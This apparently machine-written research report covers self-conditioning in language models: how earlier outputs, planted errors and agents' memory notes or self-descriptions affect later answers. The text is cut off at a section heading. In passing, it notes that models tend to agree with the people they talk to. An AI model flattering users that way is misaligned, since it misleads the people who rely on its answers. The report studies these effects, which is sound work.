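# How language models are influenced by their own earlier outputs, and what this implies for agents that reread their own self-descriptions

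## What counts as a model's own earlier text

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text, called its context, and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Tokens are words or fragments of words. Chatbots run on these models, and so do agents, programs in which a model works through a task in many steps using tools such as a search engine or a file editor.

Much of a model's context is usually text the model wrote earlier, and this text influences what it writes next. Models tend to make more mistakes after earlier mistakes, stand by answers they have already given, and rate their own writing above writing from other sources. It is less clear how much of this happens because the text is the model's own. Any text in the context has some influence, and a user's mistake might do as much harm as one the model made. The question now matters in practice because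 many agents keep notes about their work, and sometimes about themselves, and reread them in later sessions.

### One token at a time

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook, explain how a model writes with the prompt "So long and thanks for". The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, more than any other token. Suppose a random draw from the distribution picks it. The program then adds "all" to the end of the prompt and runs the model again on the longer text, which yields a new distribution. This time the draw picks "the", and the loop goes on until the reply is complete. For a prompt $c$ and a reply of $n$ tokens, the probability of the whole reply is

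$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n \mid c)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(w_i \mid c,\, w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

From the second factor on, the model's own earlier tokens are to the right of the bar, next to the prompt. A model therefore takes its own output as input even within a single sentence. Another of the textbook's prompts is the question of who wrote *The Origin of Species*. "Charles" is a likely first token, and once it is in the context, "Darwin" becomes the most probable second token. The network's parameters stay fixed while the context changes.

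The formula has no term for who produced the earlier tokens, so identical contexts give the same distribution whether the model sampled those tokens or a person typed them. Who actually wrote the tokens can therefore make a difference only through traces in the text: wording to which this particular model assigns high probability, a marker that shows whose turn it is, or a remark about who wrote what.

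### Roles in a chat

Developers first train a *base model* just to predict text, then train it further to act as an assistant, which makes it a *post-trained model*. Both kinds of model only continue a sequence of tokens, so a chat must be converted into one before a model can process it.

*Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, describes how a chat is converted into a single sequence for the model. A chat begins as a list of messages, or turns, each with a role. The system role is for standing instructions, the user role for what the person writes, and the assistant role for the model's replies. Programs for agents add a tool role for results such as those of searches and file operations. A template then joins the messages into one sequence, with marker tokens between them. The choice of markers is a convention, and Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B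 use different ones even though they were built from the same base model. The last marker usually opens a new assistant turn. If a programmer leaves it out, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

An assistant turn is thus a place in a sequence, and anyone who assembles the sequence can fill it. Anthropic tells programmers that its interface to the Claude models keeps nothing between requests by default, so their software has to send the full conversation every time. Programmers may write the earlier assistant messages in that conversation themselves, and researchers do the same in experiments. A *prefill* is text that someone else puts in an assistant turn as if the model had written it.

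This report uses *own-turn text* for any text in an assistant turn, even if the model didn't write it, and *self-generated text* for any text the model produced, even if it now appears outside an assistant turn.

### Long chats, sessions and memory notes

In one long chat, the model's earlier replies normally stay in the context word for word, each in its own assistant turn. If the conversation outgrows the context window, some systems replace the older part with a summary.

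An agent that works for weeks does so in sessions. Each session is a continuous run with one context, and the next starts without that context, so the agent has to write anything it needs to keep to a file. A *memory note* is text that an agent saves in one session and finds in its context in a later one.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, keeps notes that the model may later see only in part or with a user's edits. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, the model chooses what to save, such as build commands, debugging insights, the user's preferences, and workflow habits. At the start of every session, the program loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the main notes file, whichever is less. The model sees the rest of that file, and any separate files of notes on particular topics, only if it opens them. The notes are plain text that users can edit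 or delete at any time, so a note the model wrote may later contain a user's words.

Notes also return to the model by different routes, and no documented route puts them in an assistant turn. With the tool described in Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the model requests a file, the developer's application fetches it, and the text arrives as a tool result under a heading that gives the file's path but not its author. The only hint of who wrote the notes is in an instruction that Anthropic's software automatically adds to the system prompt, which tells the model to check "your memory directory" before doing anything else and to assume that the context could disappear at any moment.

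OpenClaw, a program that runs a model as a personal assistant with access to someone's messages, files and calendar, uses the system prompt instead. According to OpenClaw's *System prompt*, the program inserts several files there on every turn, including a memory file and SOUL.md, and by default cuts each one off at 12,000 characters. SOUL.md describes the agent and is addressed to it. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* includes the line "Each session, you wake up fresh" and ends by calling the file "yours to evolve". OpenClaw's developers wrote that text, so on the first day the context presents the file as the agent's own although the agent has written none of it. After some months of edits by the agent and the user, any given line may have been written by the developers, the agent or the user.

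### Self-conditioning, and four meanings of "own"

The term *self-conditioning* got its present sense from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, September 2025), a paper on long tasks that used it for a rise in a model's error rate when its context contains errors from earlier turns. Here it means, more broadly, the influence of a model's own earlier outputs, present in its context, on what the model writes next. Those outputs may be mistakes, correct answers, opinions or statements about the model itself. The term has an older and different meaning for diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step. It means feeding the network its own previous estimate of the clean data, a technique that *Denoising Hierarchical Representations* (2026) credits to Chen and colleagues (2023).

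The word "own" in that definition is hard to apply. To test their explanation, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained errors at a rate they chose. These errors appeared in the chat as the model's answers, although the model hadn't written them. A chat history can also leave out text the model did write. Reasoning models write out private working before they answer, and those in the same study received a history without the working from earlier turns.

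"Its own text" can mean four things:

- *Content* is what the words convey. A line is the model's own in this sense if it gives the model's answer or describes the model, whoever wrote it.
- *Real authorship* is a fact about the past: this model generated the words.
- *Position* means that the words sit in an assistant turn.
- *Stated authorship* means that other words in the context name the model as the author, as in "you wrote this". The statement may be false.

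The table below uses the sentence "I tend to be overcautious" as an example. The first four rows show that each property can occur alone, and the last two show the sentence moving from a chat into a memory note.

| How the sentence gets into the context | Describes the model | Model wrote it | In an assistant turn | Context names the model as author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer types it into the system prompt to describe the assistant | yes | no | no | no |
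| The model once wrote it as a line for a nervous pilot in a story, and a user pastes it without giving the source | no | yes | no | no |
| A developer writes an assistant turn in which the assistant plays the pilot and speaks the line | no | no | yes | no |
| A user copies the line from a printed novel and adds "you wrote this" | no | no | no | yes |
| The model gives it as an answer to a question about its habits | yes | yes | yes | no |
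| The model saves that answer to a file, and a new session receives it as a tool result | yes | yes | no | no |

The only difference between the last two rows is that the sentence is no longer in an assistant turn in the final row. A heading such as "notes you wrote earlier" would label the sentence as the model's own, but it would do the same for a sentence that a user had slipped into the file.

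Experiments can separate these properties because researchers control the whole context. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, isolated position by putting the same text in an assistant, a user or a system message and changing nothing else. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) does the same with an error, placing the false equation "5 × 16 = 96" in different roles without changing a character. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, varied both position and real authorship. They gave a model its own answers and answers from four other models to the same 20 prompts, and showed it each answer in an assistant turn, in a user turn and with no chat formatting.

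There is a case for defining a model's own earlier text by its position in the conversation. Li and colleagues argue for this when they explain why the text in their assistant messages did not need to come from the model. A deployed model has no record of what it wrote apart from the context, so it can only go by how the text is labeled there. That seems right for a chat, but it gives little guidance on a memory note, which is labeled as coming from a tool, a user or the system.

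### From these findings to agents with notes

A *self-description* is a statement by a model about its own traits, values, habits or aims. It is tempting to reason from the findings about errors and answers to agents that keep self-descriptions on file. Spelled out, the reasoning has five premises:

1. A model's earlier text, when it is in the context, changes the model's later outputs.
2. It does so partly because the text is the model's own.
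3. What marks the text as the model's own survives storage in a note and loading in a new session.
4. What holds for answers and task results also holds for self-descriptions.
5. A changed self-description changes conduct.

If all five are true, an agent's description of itself will pull it towards that description more strongly than the same words from someone else would.

Earlier text almost has to have some effect on a model's later outputs, because a different context nearly always gives a different probability distribution over the next token. The size and direction of the effect are open questions. Li and colleagues note that the probabilities can shift without changing which token is most probable, and a model with its own mistake in the context might correct it instead of adding another.

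The claim that ownership matters is much less certain. Identical tokens give identical distributions, so any effect of ownership must come from some cue in the context. A fair test therefore keeps the words fixed and changes the cue. If no cue mattered, an agent could still drift towards what its notes say, but a developer's sentence in the same file would influence it just as much. People who run agents would then need to monitor what the file contains, but not who wrote it.

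In theory, storage looks like the weakest point because it removes the assistant marker. The model's characteristic wording can survive, but only if nobody edits the note and the same model reads it later. There is also little direct evidence. G. and Lindsey used simple prompts and say they do not know how their results carry over to agents, whose contexts mix the model's own text with files and tool outputs.

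Self-descriptions also differ from the material in most of the experiments. In the task that Sinha and colleagues used, a model keeps a running total of numbers that it looks up in a list, so each answer can be checked against the list. An agent has no such list for checking "I tend to be overcautious". That sentence could have more influence because nothing in the context contradicts it, or less if post-training has already given the model steady habits that one line in a file cannot change.

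An agent with this note in its context may well call itself overcautious when a user asks, yet still request permission as often as before. If its behavior does change, it might ask for permission more often, in keeping with the description, or less often, because it treats the note as a criticism.

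## How earlier errors raise the rate of later errors

The first of the five premises is that a model's earlier text changes its later outputs. Mistakes are the easiest case to study because experimenters can count them. If errors in the context make further errors more likely, a model's error rate should climb over a long task. But this effect is hard to establish, because long tasks tend to go wrong even without it.

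### Why long tasks fail even at a constant error rate

Suppose a model gets each step of a task right with probability $p$, and a single mistake ruins the task. The probability of getting all $t$ steps right is then $p^t$. At $p = 0.99$, a 100-step task succeeds about 37% of the time.

Sinha and colleagues use the same reasoning to work out how long a task can be before the success rate falls to a chosen level $s$. They call this length the horizon, $H$. Setting $p^H = s$ and taking logarithms gives

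$$H_s(p)=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

rounded up to a whole step. For $s = 0.5$, the horizon is 69 steps at $p = 0.99$ and 693 steps at $p = 0.999$. Cutting the error rate from one in a hundred to one in a thousand therefore makes the horizon about ten times longer.

The formula assumes that accuracy is the same at every step, whatever happened before, and that the model never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues make these assumptions only for illustration.

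A steep fall in success rates as runs get longer does not show that errors cause more errors. A flawless run never has a mistake in its context, so the chance of one would be the same even if the first error doubled the rate of all later ones. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, adds that a constant error rate produces the same kind of falling curve as a rising one. Serval therefore measured the *hazard*, the probability of an error at a given step if the model has not yet made one.

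In Serval's test, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, worked through a ledger of 400 records and had to flag, among other tasks, any record it had already seen. Its hazard on that task, meaning the chance of an error at each step among runs that had not yet made one on it, rose from 0.0019 in the first 200 steps to 0.011 afterwards. Earlier errors of the same kind therefore cannot explain the rise. The extra errors involved records last seen 150 or 300 steps before, and new records that the model wrongly flagged as repeats. To find out whether errors cause later errors, an experimenter has to vary the errors while keeping the context length fixed.

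### Rewriting the history

Sinha and colleagues did this with their running-total task. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs five-letter English words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. Each turn names one or more of the words, and the model has to reply with only the new total. In their sample chat, the first turn names "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), so the correct reply is 57. The next turn names "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32), which brings the total to −39.

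A turn counted as correct if the model updated its previous total properly, even if that total was already wrong. A model that replied 58 and then −38 would have made one mistake.

With one word per turn, all the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested were close to perfect on the first turn, except the smallest ones, with 4 billion parameters. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time. If its accuracy were constant, that would mean about 95.5% per turn or lower, well below its first-turn accuracy. Accuracy on individual turns did fall as the chat went on. The models could look up values or add two numbers almost without error over long runs, but they did worse when they also had to carry a total forward.

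By turn 100, a model that has made mistakes has a long context that also contains errors. To separate the effect of length from the effect of errors, Sinha and colleagues filled the history with their artificial answers, varied the share of wrong ones from 0% upwards, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When every earlier answer is correct, any drop in accuracy from turn 1 is due to the length of the context. Any further drop as the share of wrong answers rises is due to the errors, because the turn and the format stay the same.

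Larger models declined less when the history contained no errors, and the largest (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, each with over 200 billion parameters) were still almost perfect at turn 100. But those same models got steadily worse as the error rate in the history rose.

Their explanation starts from the fact that developers train language models mostly to predict the most likely next token. In a chat full of wrong totals, another wrong total is likely. Models also learn tasks from examples in the context (in-context learning), and larger models are better at this. It helps when the examples are good, but a model may also treat its own bad answers as examples. If so, there is no reason to expect a larger model to be less affected.

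A persistent error is different from a higher error rate. Serval's ledger also required the model to write a running count of the records on every line. In 20 runs, Serval changed the count in one line of the model's own history to 10 more than the true value. The model kept counting from the wrong number in all 20, and 16 to 20 steps later it was still exactly 10 too high. It had made no new mistakes under the scoring used in the running-total task. When Serval put a reminder of the true count before every later message, all 20 runs returned to the correct count within two steps. This test involved one wrong value in a very easy task, whereas the rewritten chats contained many wrong values and gave the models a harder sum to do.

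There is less evidence about agents doing realistic work. Sinha and colleagues read through failed runs that other researchers had already annotated, looking for cases where the agent repeated earlier mistakes until the run collapsed. They estimated that roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 48% on ALFWorld (household chores simulated in text) and 33% on WebShop (simulated online shopping) resembled self-conditioning.

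In one WebShop run, for example, the agent kept rewording its query and paging through irrelevant results. Errors in the context could cause such a loop, but so could not knowing how to finish the task. The researchers note that deciding which steps are correct in such tasks is a matter of judgment, and they give this as a reason for using an artificial task.

Keeping only the most recent turns in the context let Gemma3 12B stay accurate for longer, though this works only because the task requires nothing older than the latest total. Telling models to recheck their previous total at every turn helped the Gemma3 models in the early turns, but they then ran out of context sooner because the rechecks took up space. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic errors while rechecking.

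### Exposure bias and snowballing

Researchers had earlier raised a similar worry about single tokens. In ordinary training, a model predicts each token from the real text up to that point, even if its own guess for the previous token was wrong. When it generates text, it must rely on its own earlier tokens instead. *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) warned that this mismatch can make errors accumulate quickly. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) named the problem *exposure bias*.

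Bengio and colleagues proposed mixing the model's own predictions into its training input, more often as training goes on. Ranzato and colleagues pointed out that the training target may then not fit what the model has written. If the real sentence is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk", the target for the next word is still "walk", so the model learns to write the word twice. They suggested reinforcement learning instead, in which a model produces whole outputs and receives a score for them.

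Errors may not build up in this way. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) describes errors leading to more errors, as each one moves the context further from what an ideal writer would have produced. But *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) found that models partly recover from a bad start. Generating from their own text lowered the quality somewhat, but the loss did not grow as that text got longer. The study measured the quality, diversity and consistency of the writing, and a small error may do no lasting harm to these.

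Exposure bias and the explanation from Sinha and colleagues are nearly opposites. According to the theory of exposure bias, a model does badly because it never saw contexts containing its own mistakes during training. Sinha and colleagues argue that it does badly because training successfully taught it to continue a text in the same vein, even when the text is faulty.

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, showed that the first word of an answer can be enough to lead a model into error. They put 1,500 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT and GPT-4. A third asked whether a number was prime, a third whether any US senator had both represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and a third whether a series of flights connected two cities. These questions take several steps to work out, yet the models began with "Yes" or "No" more than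 95% of the time. ChatGPT was right about 40% of the time and GPT-4 about 17%.

The models followed every wrong answer with a justification. Asked whether 10,733 is prime, GPT-4 answered no and offered the factorization 3 × 3,577. In a new session, the researchers asked whether 10,733 is divisible by 3, and GPT-4 correctly answered no. Across the three sets of questions, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims when asked about them separately, and GPT-4 rejected 87%. Zhang and colleagues call these rejected claims *snowballed hallucinations*. A lack of knowledge cannot easily account for them. The obvious alternative is that the model had already written "No" and the rest of the reply had to be consistent with that answer.

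The comparison is imperfect, though, because the follow-up question was easier than the original. In the set about prime numbers, the correct answer to the follow-up was also always "no", which would inflate the accuracy of any model inclined to say no.

### Do larger models snowball more?

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, looked for snowballing in long, free-form answers with no planted errors. Four Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, answered factual prompts with reasoning switched off, and a Claude model checked each claim by searching the web. Chakrabarti then calculated the relative risk, which is the rate of false claims immediately after a false claim divided by the rate immediately after a true one. It rose with model size, from 1.28 for the smallest model to 2.85 for the largest.

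Much of that could be due to the topic. If a model has learned nothing about a topic, it will make one false claim after another even if no claim influences the next. Chakrabarti therefore repeated the calculation using only answers that contained both true and false claims, so that the model had learned at least something about the topic. The relative risk fell but stayed above 1 for all four models. The table gives the rates behind these results, with the difference between them in the last column.

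| Qwen3 model | False after a true claim | False after a false claim | Relative risk | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 74% | 80% | 1.08 | 6 points |
| 1.7B | 48% | 68% | 1.40 | 20 points |
| 4B | 39% | 60% | 1.54 | 21 points |
| 8B | 29% | 50% | 1.71 | 21 points |

Chakrabarti's conclusion that bigger models snowball mistakes faster holds for the ratio between the rate of false claims after a false claim and the rate after a true one. But the difference between these rates stays at about 20 percentage points from 1.7 billion parameters upwards. The ratio keeps growing because larger models make fewer false claims after true ones, so the same difference is a larger relative increase. The smallest model's ratio could not have exceeded 1.35, because its false-claim rate was already 74% after true claims. The largest model was right more often after a false claim than the smallest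 was after a true one.

The control for difficulty is also only partial. An answer with nine false claims and one true one counts as mixed, so the pairs that begin with a false claim still come mostly from harder topics. Some of the 21 points may therefore reflect the topic rather than the previous claim.

Chakrabarti also ran an experiment that altered how the models chose their words after a first false claim. It used a larger reference model and measured, for each candidate token $x$, how far the two models disagreed:

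$$\delta(x)=\log p_M(x)-\log p_O(x)$$

Here $p_M$ is the probability from the model under test and $p_O$ the probability from the reference model. The method made tokens less likely if their $\delta$ was far from the average, and it kept the average fixed. False claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74% across six models from three families, so a first false claim does not make later ones inevitable. But that first claim stayed in the context throughout, and a stronger model's probabilities determined which tokens to suppress, so it is hard to say how much of the original problem the earlier error caused.

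### Models that reason before they answer

If snowballing starts when a model commits to an answer in its first word, having it work through the problem first should help. Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to their questions. The models then got every question about senators right, and their error rates fell to 10% or less on prime numbers and 30% or less on flights. Snowballing still occurred, because a mistake in the reasoning could also start it. In one case, ChatGPT wrote that a city had three onward flights when it had two, and then made up a third. When GPT-4 still reached a wrong answer, its reply contained a snowballed claim about 95% of the time.

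In the running-total task, reasoning seemed to remove the effect of earlier errors completely. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results, may weaken reasoning models' tendency to continue the pattern of a text. Alternatively, the models may think about each turn independently because the chat history leaves out their reasoning from earlier turns. The researchers read the reasoning and found that the models did not refer back to their earlier answers. The models presumably added up all the values again from the words in the user's messages.

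Gemma3 models still got worse as the error rate in the history rose, even when Sinha and colleagues told them to think step by step. This fits both explanations, because these models had no comparable training in reasoning, and their histories had to include the earlier reasoning, which the researchers had generated to match the wrong answers.

*Contextual Drag* (2026) helps to choose between the explanations. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues gave 11 reasoning models problems in math, science, code and puzzles, either on their own or after one or two failed attempts at the same problem. The models were told to check each attempt before writing a new solution. Most did much worse with the failed attempts in the context. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, Qwen3-32B fell from 65% to 41% with one failed attempt and to 30% with two, though it belongs to the same family that was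 unaffected in the running-total task. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, fell from 52% to 18% with one attempt. The strongest models lost little. GPT-5 went from 88.8% to 88.1%, and Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 98.8%.

Telling the models outright that the attempt was wrong did not solve the problem. Cheng and colleagues also compared the structure of solutions to the Game of 24, a puzzle in which a player combines four numbers to make 24. They found that the models' new solutions resembled the failed one more closely than solutions written from scratch did.

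The Qwen3 models may therefore have been protected in the running-total task because they could ignore their earlier answers. A model that has to examine an earlier attempt cannot ignore it. This favors the explanation that the Qwen3 models started afresh on each turn over the explanation that reinforcement learning makes models insensitive to errors in the context.

Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, tested the training explanation more directly, though on small models. They put three wrong answers into a chat as the model's own earlier replies and measured its accuracy on questions about social situations. Qwen2.5-3B scored 43% on average, 46% after ordinary reinforcement learning, and 63% after reinforcement learning on chats that already contained wrong answers. Models can evidently learn to disregard errors in their context, but the training has to include such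 errors, as one would expect if exposure bias were part of the problem.

### Errors the model did not make

Rewriting a model's history lets researchers choose where the errors go. Real mistakes cluster in hard problems and in runs that are going badly for other reasons, so a link between earlier and later mistakes may not show that the earlier ones caused the later ones. When researchers plant the errors, the fall in accuracy must be due to what is in the context.

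However, the model did not make the planted errors, so the method cannot show that it matters whose errors they are. Sinha and colleagues also did not test the same totals in a user's message, so their results do not show that the assistant turn matters. Even if a model did react differently to its own text, this task would hardly reveal it, because a bare number contains almost none of the wording that distinguishes one model's text from another's. The results are equally consistent with a simpler explanation, that the earlier answers act as bad examples and would do so wherever they came from.

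Nam and colleagues compared the effects of a model's own earlier errors and errors suggested by the user in GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On problems about shapes, accuracy fell by 37% on average when the model's earlier turns contained a wrong answer, and by 39% when the user suggested one. On coding problems, it fell by 36% and 45%, respectively. There is no sign in these results that a model's own mistakes do more harm than a user's. But the comparison was uneven, because in the coding test the model's mistake appeared in five earlier turns and the user's suggestion only once. Users' suggestions may also have an effect of their own, since models tend to agree with the people they talk to.

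Nam and colleagues tested small open models by placing wrong answers in the models' earlier turns. They picked these answers at random from a list of options, so many were probably ones the model would not have given. One wrong answer still lowered performance by 10% to 42%, and five lowered it by 24% to 62%. The question was the same every time, so a model could fail simply by copying an earlier answer. Copying cannot explain the running-total results, because each turn there called for a new total.

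Two experiments used errors closer to a model's real mistakes. In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) edited long answers that models had written themselves. In one task, a model had to replace each letter of a DNA sequence with its partner (A with T, C with G). They either corrupted correct letters or fixed wrong ones, then had the model write the next letter again. Fixing mistakes raised the model's accuracy, and adding errors lowered it by more. The share of correct letters in the whole answer so far had about twice the effect of the share among the last ten. The length of the answer had a separate effect, which leveled off after about 67 letters.

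Cheng and colleagues repeatedly gave GPT-OSS-20B its own previous attempt and asked for a better one. Its accuracy fell over the rounds, whereas a majority vote among independent attempts became more accurate as the number of attempts grew. In both experiments the text came from the model, but neither included a comparison with equally flawed text from another source.

Chats like these also have nothing outside the text, so the model only needs a history with the correct totals. An agent's mistakes can change files and databases, and those changes remain if someone cleans up the history. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested this by freezing agents mid-task, just after they had saved a wrong value. They then edited the history, left the wrong value in place, and let another model take over.

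GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 took over tasks in which Gemini 3.7 Flash or GPT-5.6 Luna had made mistakes, so neither was dealing with its own errors. With a truthful note about the mistake and the correct value, the new models got 66% of the next few items right, against 51% with a neutral note of the same length. When the history was rewritten so that the agent seemed to have saved the correct value all along, they got 44% right, against 50% with the original history. Removing the visible error made things worse because the record no longer matched the facts. The two edits are not exactly comparable, since the note came from a user and the rewritten step appeared as the agent's own.

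## What changes when a model's earlier replies are deleted

Experiments with planted errors show how much damage a bad history can do, but in an ordinary conversation the model's earlier replies are mostly reasonable, with a mistake here and there. The first premise covers those replies too, and researchers can measure their influence directly by deleting them and seeing how the next reply changes. Much of this work started from the finding that models do far worse when a user explains a task bit by bit.

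### One task, whole or in pieces

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took 600 instructions from existing benchmarks and split each into pieces. The tasks were writing Python functions, database queries, calls to software tools, table captions and document summaries, and solving school math problems. In one math problem, Jay can build 20 snowballs an hour but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he needs to reach 60. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives one fact per turn.

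A small model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user, choosing which piece to reveal next and rewording it to suit the conversation. The conversation ended when the model under test, which could try several times, answered correctly or when no pieces were left.

Even so, the 15 models scored 39% lower on average when the task came in pieces over several messages. GPT-4.1 fell from 93% to 46% on database queries and from 92% to 71% on math. The models kept 95% of their original score when they received all the pieces as a list in a single message, so splitting the instructions had lost little information.

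Laban's team repeated the test on recent models and found that the drop in accuracy had shrunk only from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) reports drops of up to roughly 30% when users change what they want partway through.

When a user gives a task in pieces over a conversation instead of in a single message, the context is longer, the facts are scattered across the user's messages, and the model's own replies sit between them. To help separate these effects, Laban and colleagues added a last message that repeated every piece, and tested this on four of their tasks. GPT-4o scored 91% when it received the list of pieces on its own, 77% when the list came at the end of the conversation, and 59% in the conversation without it. Restating the facts recovered about 18 points, so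 the scattering accounts for part of the loss. The other 14 points must come from something earlier in the context, which contained the user's messages as well as the model's replies.

Laban and colleagues blame answers that the model gives too early. On the code and math tasks, the average final score was 31 when the model first attempted a full answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64 when it waited until the last fifth. But a model may wait because the opening question is obviously incomplete, and such problems could be easier for other reasons.

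*Found in Conversation* (2026) reports a more direct test, in which training Llama-3.1-8B to defer its answer raised its accuracy on tasks given in pieces from 45% to 72%. However, the training also taught the model how to answer on the final turn.

Translation was an exception, as GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini performed no worse when the user supplied a document two sentences at a time. In the other tasks, a new fact can make the whole answer wrong. In translation, a new sentence rarely changes how the earlier ones should be translated, so the model can keep what it has written and add to it.

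Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, asked GPT-4o to trace wrong final answers to their source, and it attributed 70% to 90% of them to the model's earlier replies. They also found that the final answer closely resembled the reply before it, equally so whether the conversation ended well or badly. Resemblance alone is weak evidence of influence, because the same model working on the same problem will tend to write similar things anyway. But if the model does rely on its earlier replies regardless of their quality, deleting them should help in some conversations and hurt in others.

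### Real chats without the replies

In the simulated conversations, the user always reveals a single problem gradually. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, instead used 350 real conversations of five to ten exchanges each. They took 200 from WildChat, a log of people's chats with ChatGPT, and 150 from ShareLM, a collection of chats that users contributed.

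GPT-5.2 and three open models (GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model) answered each user message after the first, once with the full history and once with each of several reduced histories. GPT-5 then compared the answers on quality and on how well they stayed on topic. The table counts the models that did about as well with the reduced history, using a lenient criterion that allowed a small shortfall.

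| What the model saw besides the current message | Quality held up | Stayed on topic |
|---|---|---|
| The user's messages and a one-sentence summary of each reply | 3 of 4 models | 4 of 4 |
| Only the last exchange | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| The user's messages, with a placeholder for each reply | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Nothing | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Models often did better with summaries of their earlier replies than with the full replies. In one coding chat, the user asked for a new function. The model reused most of a function from the first turn instead of writing the new one when it had the full history, but it wrote the right function when it had summaries.

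The placeholder did worse because some requests make no sense without the earlier replies. GPT-5 classified 36.4% of the users' messages as new requests that stood on their own, such as a question about Python in the middle of a chat. Removing the replies made little difference for these. Another 30.5% gave concrete feedback, such as asking for the code in Python rather than Java, and the remaining 33.1% referred back without giving concrete feedback.

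Huang and colleagues found that a model can often answer a follow-up without its earlier replies if the user's messages contain the needed material, for instance when every question is about a passage the user pasted in. It can't when the user refers to something in a reply. For example, one user asked for references and then wrote, "The second one is not working." To respond, the model would need only the earlier reply that listed the references.

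Despite the paper's title, the models in the main test had not written the replies, which came from the logs. Huang and colleagues also ran a version with each model's own replies. In that version, the DeepSeek model and GPT-OSS-20B did better without the replies, although the DeepSeek result reversed when the judge saw only final answers. Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2 still wrote better answers with the replies.

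A model's own replies may do more harm than the logged ones for reasons other than who wrote them. The logged replies came from GPT-4 and other leading models, and a small model's replies may be worse. The users were also responding to the logged replies, so their follow-ups may not fit what another model wrote.

Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 729 GPT-5.2 answers for harm caused by earlier replies and flagged 104 of them (14.3%). In one chat, the user asked for a plot made with UMAP, a method for drawing complex data in two dimensions, and then asked to switch to another method, t-SNE. GPT-5.2 carried over a UMAP setting that the t-SNE code couldn't use.

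To test whether context length caused the errors, Huang and colleagues replaced the earlier replies with equally long passages from Wikipedia or random code. They did this for the 96 answers in the three most common categories of harm, and Haiku flagged none of the new answers. This suggests that length alone does not produce these errors. But the result was almost guaranteed, because a model can't carry over a setting from a deleted reply. In one of the new answers, GPT-5.2 apologized for the garbage in "my earlier replies", although it had written none of it.

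### Replacing every reply with "Acknowledged"

In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with replies that the models had written themselves. (This is not the Li team that moved text between roles.) They gave Laban's tasks in pieces to five models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B. After each conversation, they kept the user's messages word for word, replaced every reply except the last with "Acknowledged", and had the same model write the last reply again.

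Over 2,973 runs, deleting the models' earlier replies raised the average score from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gain of 0.027 (95% confidence interval 0.013 to 0.041) is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. It recovered only about a seventh of the 0.186 that the five models lost on average when they received the task in pieces.

The average change is small because larger effects partly cancel out. Scores rose by 0.223 on calls to software tools and fell by 0.133 on code, where an earlier draft probably helps when the user adds a requirement. Four of the models gained, but DeepSeek V3.2 lost 0.149. On the four tasks scored as pass or fail, deleting the replies turned 303 of 595 failures into passes (50.9%) and 195 of 1,329 passes into failures (14.7%). There were more than twice as many passes as failures to begin with, so the net gain was only 108 of 1,924 runs, or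 about 6 percentage points.

Changing a long reply to one word also shortens the context, which could have helped by itself. Li and colleagues therefore repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement had as many words as the original reply. In the 264 runs comparing the two methods, the short version raised scores by 0.069 and the long version by 0.068. Shortening the context therefore explains almost none of the gain, at least for text as monotonous as one repeated word. Both gains are larger than the 0.027 for the full set, but the smaller sample gives a less precise estimate, with a confidence interval of 0.024 to 0.115 that includes 0.027.

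Like all such replays, this one is limited because it kept the user's messages the same, although a real user who received only "Acknowledged" would surely have written something else.

### One reply at a time

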